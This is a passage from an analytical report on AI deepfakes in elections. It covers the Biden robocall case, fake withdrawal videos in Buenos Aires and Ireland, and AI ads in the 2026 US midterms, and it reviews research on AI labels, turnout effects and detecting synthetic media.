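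Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, investigated the calls and described how he made them in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Kramer paid a New Orleans magician $150 to clone the voice with commercial software. He had the calls display the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name. He sent a calling company a list of past Democratic primary voters, and the company placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 pm. Kramer said the calls went to 5,000 people. Fewer probably heard the whole message, since many people hang up on recorded calls.

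Within minutes, at about 6:17 pm, a man who had just received the message called the former chair, who got ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers by about 8 pm. One woman said that President Biden had called her and that she wanted her name off the list, so at least one person seems to have believed the voice was his.

On Monday morning the former chair reported the calls to the state attorney general. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office announced the same day, in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), that the message appeared to be artificial, and the White House confirmed that it was fake. Voters who followed the news had most of a day to learn this before the polls opened, but it is unknown how many people on Kramer's list did.

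NHPR (2024), the state's public radio network, reported that officials also told voters they could still vote in November if they took part in the primary. A voter who recognised the voice as fake could still have believed the advice to "save your vote" or the claim that voting on Tuesday would help Trump, because neither depended on who was speaking. The robocall could therefore have discouraged some people who knew it was fake, and a warning about the voice alone would not have helped them.

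### What the courts decided

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer's offence was sending false caller information with intent to defraud and cause harm, and the FCC did not have to show that anyone had acted on the message. Lingo Telecom, which carried some of the calls, settled for $1 million.

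In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer testified that he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. His defence argued that the suppression law did not cover the primary, which the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned, and that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate there. Jurors could have accepted these arguments and still thought the calls had kept people at home.

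The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call also sued Kramer. He never responded, so the court entered a default against him in August 2024 and took their allegations as true without a trial. The *Report and Recommendation* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire proposed $7,500 in damages for each voter and an injunction against Kramer, and a judge approved it in an *Order* (2025) the following month. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Kramer told reporters that he would not pay, and that he had ignored the case because a jury had already acquitted him. But the default came about ten months before the acquittal.

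All three voters realised that the call was not from Biden, and they all voted. However, people who join a lawsuit about voting rights are probably harder to discourage than most. The court did not need evidence that anyone had stayed at home, because the Voting Rights Act also forbids attempts to intimidate or coerce voters.

### Turnout in the New Hampshire primary

Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer denied his robocall had suppressed turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily. Biden won with more than 79,000 write-in votes, according to NHPR's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024), but he could have won easily even if the robocall had kept some of his supporters at home.

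Turnout seems to support Kramer better, but the forecast used for comparison was uncertain. AllSides' *Voter turnout for New Hampshire primary exceeds secretary of state prediction* (2024) reports that voters cast 121,152 Democratic ballots, 38% more than the 88,000 that the secretary of state, David Scanlan, had predicted. His Republican forecast was off by less than 0.4%, which might suggest skill, but he told NHJournal that picking the number was "part science, part art, but mostly luck". The Democratic total was especially hard to predict because an organised campaign was asking people to write in a sitting president's name. The Concord Monitor (2024) cites Lyndon Johnson in 1968 as an earlier president who relied on write-ins.

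The forecast missed by 33,152 ballots, far more than the robocall could have cost. Suppose each of the 9,581 calls reached a different person and made that person five percentage points less likely to vote:

9,581 × 0.05 ≈ 479 votes

That is 0.4% of the Democratic ballots. Even if every call had kept one voter at home, the loss would have been less than a third of the forecasting error. The high turnout is therefore compatible with almost any effect on the people who heard the call.

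Researchers could have run a much better test by looking up the people on Kramer's list in the voter file and comparing their turnout with that of other Democrats who had voted in the same past elections. With 5,000 to 9,600 people called and a much larger comparison group, they would have had a good chance of detecting a drop in turnout of 1.5 to 2 percentage points. No one seems to have published such a study.

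### Fakes that announce a withdrawal

A fake can also make voting seem pointless by announcing that a candidate has dropped out. The night before Buenos Aires elected its city legislature in May 2025, social media accounts supporting Argentina's president, Javier Milei, posted a fake video of former president Mauricio Macri. *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (Buenos Aires Times, 2025) reports that the fake Macri announced that his party was withdrawing its candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and endorsed Milei's spokesman, Manuel Adorni.

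Representatives of Macri's side complained to the Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires at 10:57 pm, according to its ruling, *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025). The tribunal ordered the social network X to remove the posts the representatives had identified. People had already shared the video widely by the time fact-checkers flagged it as false. Polls opened a few hours later.

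This video was more likely to change votes than turnout, because it directed Lospennato's supporters to another candidate. Macri said at a party breakfast on election day that the people behind it had failed to sway voters because the truth was more powerful (La Nación, *Patricia Bullrich respaldó a LLA tras el video falso*). No votes had been counted yet, so he could not have known whether it had swayed anyone.

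An Irish fake that October targeted turnout more directly. Two days before the presidential election, Facebook removed a video made to look like a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to end her campaign. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* describes how a fake RTÉ correspondent then said that the election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically. Anyone who believed that, including Humphreys's own supporters, would have had no reason to vote.

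The fake video of Catherine Connolly stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Mr O'Leary of Ireland's Electoral Commission later told a parliamentary committee that his office "caught it within minutes of it appearing online", RTÉ reported. If both accounts are right, officials knew about the video for nearly all of that time, while people kept watching it.

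Osborne's *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says* reports that Facebook users viewed the video almost 30,000 times. They shared it nearly 200 times. The Irish Post gives nearly 200,000 views, which seems to include other videos from the same account. If 30,000 different voters had seen the fake, and one in a hundred had believed it and stayed at home as a result, Ireland would have lost 300 votes, or at most 0.01 percentage points of turnout in an electorate of more than three million.

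Voters in Ireland, where Connolly won, also had two days when any genuine news bulletin would have shown them that the campaign was still going on. Voters in Buenos Aires had one night, so a fake there was more likely to reach people who would hear no correction before they voted.

### The 2026 midterms

Brumfiel reported that campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used AI to improve their own candidate's image and to make opponents look bad. Most of the AI ads did not tell anyone to stay at home, so they resemble ordinary advertising more than they resemble the robocall.

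Campaigns and other groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to a count that Deck (2026) cites in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. In the same count, 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The spending was still less than 2% of campaign advertising, which had passed $10 billion by late October, as Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

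Deepfakes accounted for only part of this money. An October count by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, found 220 ads and at least $137 million in spending on them. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, explains that the count included ads made only partly with AI, so an ad with one generated background could count as much as one with a fake candidate.

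In a poll published on 14 October, 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *Scripps News poll*). More than 70% of the campaigns' AI videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The 43% doesn't measure how many people the ads deceived, because anyone who still believed a fake would have answered no, and others may have mistaken a genuine ad for a fake. If their answers are accurate, these voters were fooled by a fake and later found out, but a poll like this cannot show whether the fake changed their opinions or made them less likely to vote.

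Talarico won the Texas Senate race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country. Javaid (2026) reports his win in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, an NPR analysis in which Republican strategists say that campaigns are still learning to use AI. His win alone doesn't support the headline's claim, because we don't know what his margin would have been without the ads. If he won by three points (an invented figure), his margin without them might have been five points, the same three, or only one if the ads caused a backlash against Paxton.

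Other factors may also have affected the Texas race. In late September, Dale Leal's newspaper, El País, reported that Republicans were warning that nominating Paxton had been a mistake and that they expected to lose the seat. Nationally, the Republicans, who were behind nine-tenths of the AI ads, suffered heavy losses. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, though, and the Republicans would probably have done so in 2026 without AI ads, so simply comparing spending with results cannot show that the ads caused the losses.

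Turnout totals are also weak evidence of whether synthetic media kept people from voting. Campaigns advertise most in close races, so states with many AI ads might well have had higher turnout even if the ads discouraged some people. Comparisons between elections are also unreliable. New Hampshire voters cast about 444,000 ballots in the two main primaries of 2024, compared with about 539,000 in 2016, when neither party had a president running for re-election. An hour of robocalls is not a plausible explanation for that drop.

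### How many people deepfakes reach

A deepfake that hardly anyone sees cannot affect national turnout much, so it matters how widely deepfakes spread. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) studied 187,778 posts with images on X, Bluesky and Reddit from 24 to 29 April 2025, around the federal election on 28 April. An automatic detector flagged images as AI-made, and other AI models classified each flagged post's apparent purpose and its author's political leaning.

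The detector flagged 5.9% of the images. In a test on 1,220 images from the same platforms, it had correctly identified 77.9% of the fakes and 99.2% of the real images. If it performed equally well on the whole collection, the true share of deepfakes was a little higher:

(0.059 − 0.008) / (0.779 − 0.008) ≈ 6.6%

The 0.008 is the share of real images that the detector wrongly flags. Real images far outnumber fakes, so even at this low error rate, about one flagged image in eight was probably real.

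Few of these images attracted much attention. On X, deepfakes made up 7.9% of the posts but only 0.5% of the views, so the average deepfake got about a seventeenth as many views as the average genuine image. Nearly half of the deepfakes were harmless or unrelated to politics, and the politically harmful ones accounted for 0.1% of views. Accounts with small followings posted most of them.

Images that imitated real photographs or news were less common but drew more views than most other political deepfakes. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from a few believable fakes rather than from a large number of fakes. The view counts fit that conclusion, but they do not show whether anybody believed the images.

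The Canadian figures are reassuring, but only about still images on three platforms during one week. They do not cover video, audio, or sites such as Facebook, where the fake Connolly bulletin appeared. A study like this would also miss robocalls. An average over millions of views can hide a fake that reaches a small group of voters at the right moment, as Kramer's calls were meant to do.

### What attack-ad research can and cannot replace

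No randomised study seems to have linked exposure to a deepfake, detected or not, with recorded turnout. There also does not yet seem to be an academic study of how AI ads affected turnout in the 2026 midterms. One may still come, since states can take months to add an election to their voter files.

Research on ordinary attack advertising offers some indirect evidence about AI attack ads. The field studies of Acronym's online ads and of presidential television ads found effects on total turnout close to zero. A deepfake criticising a candidate would have to discourage voters much more than ordinary advertising does to keep many people at home, and the Elizabeth Warren experiment gives little reason to expect that.

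Attack-ad research is a poor guide to fakes like the robocall or the Irish bulletin. An attack ad gives people reasons to dislike a candidate, and they can dislike both candidates and still vote. Someone who believes that the election is cancelled will stay at home however much they care about it. The effect on each believer could be close to total, so the effect on turnout depends mainly on how many people see the fake and still believe it on election day. Suppose 1% of registered voters see it, a tenth of them believe it, and 60% of the believers would otherwise have voted:

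0.01 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points

In a state with four million registered voters, that is 2,400 votes. The loss would be too small to notice in the turnout figures, but it could decide a very close race if most of the believers supported the same candidate.

Researchers cannot directly measure how many people synthetic media has kept from voting, because it would be unethical, and often illegal, to tell randomly chosen voters that an election has been cancelled. They could instead randomise who receives a correction. After a robocall like Kramer's, election officials could text a correction to a random half of the people called and a random half of a similar group who were not called. The second group is needed because any message about an election may remind people to vote. If the text raised turnout by 1.5 percentage points among people who got the call and by 0.5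 points among the others, the one-point difference would be lost turnout that the correction had restored. The total loss would probably be larger, since some people would ignore the text. Officials would have to prepare the experiment in advance, because in New Hampshire they had less than two days to respond.

AI attack ads are easier to study. A campaign could show some voters an AI version of an ad, others a conventional version with the same script, and others nothing, then check the voter file to see who voted. Adding a prominent warning to half of the AI versions would show whether knowing that an ad is fake changes its effect on turnout. Like other field studies of turnout, the study would need hundreds of thousands of voters.

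## Do labels reduce the influence of synthetic political media?

Some AI labels are *process labels*, such as "made with AI", which describe how an item was made. Others are *harm labels*, such as "false" or "misleading", which warn that the item could deceive. The disclaimer on "King James" was a process label.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a process label should change a viewer's mind about a claim:

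odds of truth with the label = odds before × (share of true items labelled / share of false items labelled)

A label that shows only that AI was used helps viewers judge whether a claim is true only if false posts use AI more often than true ones. Suppose a viewer thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If 20% of true posts and 60% of false posts carry an AI label, seeing the label should lower the viewer's estimate that the claim is true from 50% to 25%. If 30% of both carry one, the estimate should stay at 50%. The label therefore becomes less useful as honest campaigns adopt the same tools.

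The effect of a label also depends on whether the AI-made part serves as evidence. A photograph of an arrest is evidence that the arrest happened, but not if a computer generated it. The reasons in an argument against importing medicines are equally good or bad whoever wrote them. A reader who learns that AI wrote a true message therefore has little cause to reject it.

Labeling an attack ad as AI-generated gives viewers little reason to forgive its target. They still don't know whether he did what the ad shows, because AI can illustrate a real quotation as easily as an invented one. A harm label, which warns that the content may mislead, is more relevant, although belief echoes suggest that some dislike can remain even when viewers accept the label.

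### Label wording, belief and sharing

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared process and harm labels in two preregistered experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. A control group saw no label, and everyone else saw one in a small banner below the image.

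In the first experiment, with 3,223 people, an "AI-Generated" banner lowered belief in the post's main claim by 0.14 standard deviations. A "Manipulated" banner lowered it by 0.27 and a "False" banner by 0.23, though the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance.

The second experiment, with 4,356 people, gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers varied the process and harm statements separately. The published estimates imply these effects on belief:

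| Banner | Type | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Edited or digitally altered | Process | −0.17 |
| Generated using AI | Process | −0.23 |
| Could mislead people | Harm | −0.21 |
| Altered and could mislead | Both | −0.28 |
| Generated using AI and could mislead | Both | −0.34 |

Telling people that AI had made an image lowered their belief about as much as telling them that the image could mislead. Many people evidently treat the use of AI as a sign of falsehood, which happened to be right in this experiment because every image was misleading. The banner that combined both messages lowered belief the most, but by less than the two separate effects added together (0.44).

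On average, the banners reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, which are small effects by the usual convention.

The plain AI label had even less effect on sharing. It changed people's stated willingness to share the post by −0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and −0.07 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. The other three banners reduced willingness to share in the first experiment. People often share things for reasons other than believing them, so a label that lowers belief may not slow the spread of a fake.

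Wittenberg and colleagues asked about belief after a short unrelated task, so the labels' effects lasted at least a few minutes. But the experiments can't show how much influence the posts still had after labeling, because everyone in the control group had seen them too. They also didn't measure attitudes toward the people in the images. Some participants wrote that they hadn't noticed the banner at first, and more people would probably miss it in a busy feed.

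### Policy messages that readers knew were AI-written

A label can fail to make a message less persuasive even if people believe the label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short message about geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers attributed them to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

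The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. Readers who saw the AI label were 0.11 points more supportive than readers who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label therefore removed at most about 18% of the persuasion (1.73 / 9.74), and the best estimate is that it removed none. The label also had no detectable effect on how accurate readers thought the messages were or how willing they were to share them.

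Disbelief in the label can't explain this result, since 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, and 89.3% of those who saw the human label believed it even though it was false. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that 92% of the two groups combined believed their label, and notes that older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

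The experiment's conditions probably made the labelled messages more persuasive than they would be in a campaign. The researchers corrected factual errors, chose issues on which few people have firm views, and described the AI as an expert. Also, 31% of readers who saw no label guessed that AI had written the message, which made them more like the readers who saw a label. It is also reasonable to stay persuaded by accurate reasons after learning who wrote them. The result is good evidence that an AI label does not stop arguments from persuading people, but much weaker evidence about the effect of labelling a forged confession.

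Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a similar pattern in a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article, formatted like a BBC page, about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work). For half of them, the article ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The line lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but did not detectably change support for it.

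The label may have lowered perceived accuracy partly because participants were unfamiliar with generative AI. The published estimates imply that it reduced ratings by about 0.08 points among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, compared with 0.24 among everyone else. Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, so a similar label may have less effect now if people have become more familiar with the technology.

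Other experiments have found that labels have a larger effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. However, people can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds, so the before-and-after ratings that Gallegos and colleagues used are a better test of persuasion.

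### Who pays for a labelled attack ad?

Labels on attack ads seem to hurt the attacker without helping the target. Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about a thousand people ads for fictional candidates in county commission races. Scott Brennen, who led the team, described the study in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

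Some ads carried Michigan's required label, which states that the video was manipulated and shows "speech or conduct that did not occur". Others carried Florida's, a pure process label that states only that some or all of the video was made with generative AI. The rest had no label.

Without a label, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally trustworthy and appealing. Adding a label lowered the attacker's ratings but did not change the target's. Brennen called this a "backfire effect", meaning that the label hurt the ad's sponsor, not that it strengthened a false belief. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* quotes him as saying that participants rated the target above the attacker when the ad was labeled.

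The study compared ads with and without labels, so it can't show whether the ad hurt the target's rating in the first place. The rating may have stayed the same because the ad had done no damage, not because the ad still had influence despite the label.

The labels had small effects, partly because many viewers did not notice them. Participants marked down candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not candidates from the other party, whom they already rated poorly. Participants were also more likely to say they would flag or report ads with a disclaimer, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

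Political consultants later tested labels themselves. They have an interest in the answer because labelling rules apply to the ads they make. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents to a 2026 survey by their trade body, the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), said they used AI at least weekly. The AAPC Foundation presents its study of labels, *Disclosed But Not Understood*, as research by the people who create and test political messages.

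Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports on a study that used a mock ad in which a mayoral candidate promoted himself and contrasted himself with his opponent. One version had an AI-generated voice and facial expressions, and the other used no AI. Some participants saw a disclaimer that AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad, and all participants recorded their moment-to-moment reactions. Approval of the message dropped sharply when the disclaimer appeared, and the disclaimer reduced trust even when the ad contained no AI. Disclaimers in larger type reduced trust more, while many viewers missed the ones in smaller type.

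This finding supports the consultants' complaint that broad disclosure rules penalise harmless uses of AI. The consultants have an interest in that result, but the university study also found that labels hurt sponsors and that many people overlook them. However, Campaigns & Elections doesn't give the sample size or the size of the drop, and a drop while the text is on screen may not last until the end of the ad. The wording also matters, because "manipulated", unlike "made with AI", is an accusation.

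FiftyPlusOne suggests that such a disclaimer could make voters more sceptical of an AI ad's claims about Talarico. That is possible, but voters can distrust the claims and still like him less after seeing the ad.

Campaigns might avoid using deepfakes if voters penalised parties they already know for doing so. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, found no sign that voters do this. In June 2024, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, read about such use by Republican candidates, or read nothing. Neither text lowered favourability towards the responsible party in any of the three groups, even though partisans recognised that their own side had broken a norm. Statistical tests ruled out a substantial change in favourability.

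This result probably differs from the New York University one because people were rating different things. An invented commission candidate has no record, so one labelled ad is a large part of what a voter knows about her, while opinions of the two big parties rest on years of experience. Jungherr and colleagues also used short written descriptions, which may provoke less anger than an actual deepfake. Labels most likely hurt unfamiliar candidates a little and established parties hardly at all. No experiment seems to have tested the intermediate case of a well-known politician who runs a labelled fake.

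In a separate experiment by the same team, with 1,985 people, 38% of those who read about deceptive campaign uses of AI supported a complete stop to AI development, compared with 29% of the control group. A party that uses deepfakes can therefore increase public demand for regulation without losing support.

### Do unlabelled items gain credibility?

If a platform labels only some items, viewers may assume that it has checked the others and found nothing wrong. Psychologists call the resulting rise in trust the *implied truth effect*. They first found it with warnings on false news. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists with those warnings even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

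Some extra trust is reasonable. If a share f of clips are fake and the platform labels a share s of the fakes, and nothing else, then the share of fakes among the remaining clips is

f(1 − s) / (1 − fs)

If 20% of clips are fake and the platform labels 60% of the fakes, about 9% of the unlabelled clips are fake (0.08 / 0.88). A viewer should therefore trust an unlabelled clip more than before the platform started labelling, but would be wrong to treat 9% as zero or to assume that a clip is truthful because nobody used AI to make it.

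*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test of AI labels so far. In the study, 1,354 participants from the United States and the European Union judged the claims in 24 social media posts. Twelve claims were true and twelve were false, and each set of twelve had six posts with AI-generated images and six with human-made ones. One group saw no labels, a second saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw some labels on the wrong posts.

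Participants treated the labels as a guide to truth. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, labelling had these effects:

| Claim | Image | Change in the share who believed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | About 3 points lower |
| False | Human-made | About 3 points higher |
| True | AI-generated | About 5 points lower |
| True | Human-made | No detectable change |

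The labels helped with the posts they were meant for but did harm on other posts. Overall, participants who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d = 0.05), a barely statistically significant difference.

Outside the experiment, whether labels reduce overall belief in false posts depends on how many of those posts use AI images. Suppose a viewer sees 100 false posts, 20 with AI images and 80 with ordinary photographs in a false context. At these rates, labels would lead the viewer to believe 0.6 fewer of the AI posts and 2.4 more of the others, a net increase of 1.8. If most false posts used AI images, labels would reduce belief overall.

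Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no implied truth effect when they labelled news headlines as AI-generated. People may react differently to images, which seem more like proof than headlines do. Labels might also distract viewers from older forms of deception without making them think that anyone has checked the unlabelled posts. This would produce the same results as an implied truth effect, but explaining what the platform checks would then do little good.

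Labels may work partly by letting people compare labeled and unlabeled items in the same feed. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites an experiment in which attributing Airbnb profiles to AI lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human writing. That could partly explain why the label on a single policy message had no effect on its readers.

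The effect is probably real but small for images in a mixed feed. The evidence for AI labels comes mainly from one experiment, which excluded posts that clearly leaned left or right. Partisans who want to believe an attack may believe it whether or not they notice a missing label, or they may treat the missing label as proof.

### Before, during or after exposure

A warning shown before a video lets viewers discount what they hear as they hear it. In the bribe and hit-and-run experiments, full-screen warnings removed between about a third and nearly two-thirds of a deepfake's effect on judgements of guilt. No study of small labels on finished ads has found a reduction close to that size, though none of those studies measured judgements of guilt.

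A label shown during a video competes with it for viewers' attention. Sponsors want the label to be small, and viewers often miss small labels. They notice larger ones but, as the consultants found, also lose more trust in the sponsor. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports in its review of the research that a label's design affects how much people trust the label, but that its presence did not significantly change how they said they would engage with the post.

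A notice shown after exposure reaches viewers who have already formed an impression. The ChatGPT line at the end of the British article lowered perceived accuracy but not support for the policy. Yet the fact-checks in Dan's experiment also came afterwards, and they removed most of the harm to an invented politician. A late notice's content may therefore matter more than its timing. This is uncertain because none of these experiments compared the same notice before, during and after the same video, though a researcher could easily do so with a one-sentence notice.

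People can at least remember labels for a while. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 participants labelled videos of Joe Biden, some real and some fake. Participants later classified 93.8% of the fakes and 84.2% of the real videos correctly. Republicans and people who disliked Biden did better.

A full correction has the advantage of supplying the facts. Only a correction would let viewers of "King James" discard the invented parts and keep the true ones. Labeling it just "false" would itself mislead them, because Talarico did say some of it.

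Other evidence also favours explanation. In the warehouse fire experiments and later ones like them, people gave up a false cause more readily when they had a true one to replace it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also describe a Twitter study in which warning labels had no overall effect on interaction with posts, but labels that gave context or a good explanation could reduce it.

Explaining a fake video takes more work than labeling it, because someone has to find out what Talarico really said, while software can add an "AI-generated" label in seconds. The explanation must also address the right question. Rebuttals of the fake Pelosi and Buma speeches disputed what the politicians seemed to say, but did not restore the politicians' reputations.

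### From belief to turnout

The evidence differs by outcome as well as by type of notice.

| Notice | Belief in the claim | Attitude to the person shown | Attitude to the sponsor | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on the item | Lower for misleading images | No change found for targets of attack ads | Slightly lower for unfamiliar candidates | Not measured |
| Specific warning beforehand | Lower, but still above the level without the fake | Still worse than without the fake | Not tested | Not measured |
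| Correction afterwards | Much lower at first, then partly returns | Partial or full recovery | Lower for politicians who make false claims | Stated willingness to vote only |

No study of AI labels seems to have measured turnout. The closest evidence comes from Jungherr and colleagues, who asked Americans in a survey whether particular uses of AI would make politics more interesting and increase voter engagement. Only 29% said this of deepfakes that attack an opponent. These answers are guesses about other people, and nobody checked them against voting records.

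Brennen told Marketplace that labels might affect turnout more than their small average effects suggest. He argued that ads rarely change whom people vote for but can bring a candidate's own supporters to the polls, and those supporters were the people who rated candidates lower when their ads were labelled. The argument is reasonable, but a voter can think slightly less of a candidate and still vote to stop the opponent.

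The field experiments on ordinary advertising also imply a limit on how much a label could change turnout. If an ad changes total turnout by 0.2 percentage points, a label that fully cancelled the ad's effect would change turnout by the same amount. A label could have a larger effect only if it mobilised or discouraged voters itself, for example by making the target's supporters angry enough to vote.

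The wording of a label is crucial when a fake gives false information about voting. If a bulletin announcing that the election has been called off is labelled "made with AI", voters still don't know whether to believe it, because a real broadcaster could use a synthetic voice. A notice that voting will go ahead on Friday gives them the information they need.

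## How much synthetic political media is detected and labelled in time?

Everyone in the labelled group of an experiment gets the label, but online viewers get one only if somebody has identified the item as synthetic and labelled it in time. A viewer may notice something odd, software may classify the item as AI-made, or the file may carry a record of its origin. All three methods of detection miss many fakes in ordinary use.

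### What viewers notice

People rarely notice a good deepfake unless they are looking for one. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed 1,080 people in Britain five videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Among viewers who saw only genuine videos, 34.1% reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of those who saw four genuine videos and one high-quality deepfake. A third group learned in advance that at least one video was fake, and 21.6% picked out only the deepfake.

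That is close to the 20% they would have scored by choosing one video at random, but the test was strict because one wrong answer about any of the five videos counted as failure. Someone with an independent 74% chance of judging each video correctly would get all five right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22).

Viewers did much better with presidents they knew well. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could tell real speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden from invented ones. In one experiment, participants recognised 87% of the deepfakes, which had actors' voices. In a later experiment with improved fakes, they recognised 83% of those with actors' voices and 72% of those with computer-generated speech. Sound helped a great deal, as participants in the first experiment were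 right 57% of the time with a transcript, 64% with silent video and 86% with video and sound.

Those fakes are now several generations old. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short clips each, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The clips were silent, and the score is almost the same as for silent video in the older Trump and Biden experiments, so it isn't evidence that detection has collapsed since then. The clips also showed everyday scenes, so viewers had no familiar politician to compare with. Nobody seems to have repeated the political test, with sound, on current generators.

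*Synthetic Realities* (2026), a smaller study with 87 participants, found an overall accuracy of 60%. Viewers recognised 79% of clips that AI had animated from a still image but only 43% of clips generated from a written prompt. They also mistook about a third of the real footage for AI.

People's confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues predicted their average score almost exactly, but overestimated their rank against other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident about individual clips were more likely to call them human-made and more willing to share them.

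Researchers got all these accuracy scores by asking people to judge whether a clip was real, but people scrolling through a feed get no such prompt. Feuerriegel cites research on manipulated images in which only 2% of participants examined a picture systematically, for instance by zooming in, without being told to.

### What software catches

A detector is trained on examples of real and generated footage, then estimates which a new video more closely resembles. Because generators keep changing, a detector may do badly on newer videos even if it does well on those it was trained on.

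*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) compared detectors on several types of AI video. General-purpose AI models tuned for detection caught an average of 70.5% of videos generated from text, 42.7% of those generated from a supplied first frame, and 28.3% of those generated from supplied first and last frames. More traditional detectors showed no consistent decline. A convincing fake of a particular politician usually has to start from pictures of that politician, so the lower figures may be more relevant to elections.

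The pattern is roughly the reverse of the one in *Synthetic Realities*, where people found image-based clips the easiest to spot. The two studies used different videos, so the reversal may be a coincidence. If it isn't, human reviewers and software would catch more fakes together than either alone.

Fake still images may be easier for software to detect. The detector in the Canadian election study caught more than three-quarters of the fakes in its test and rarely flagged real images as fake.

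### Provenance data and watermarks

A label is much more dependable when the platform reads a mark left by the tool that made the file than when it relies on a detector's estimate. Many AI tools record a file's origin in its *metadata*, the information stored alongside the picture or sound. The best-known standard for this is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Other tools put an invisible *watermark* in the content itself, as Google does with SynthID. A platform learns very little from a missing mark, because the file could be genuine, could come from a tool that adds no marks, or could have lost its mark before reaching the platform.

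In a test on 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools, posted them on four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

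A platform may recognise the marks added by its owner's AI tools but not those added by a competitor's. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports in *AI disclosure on social media* that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

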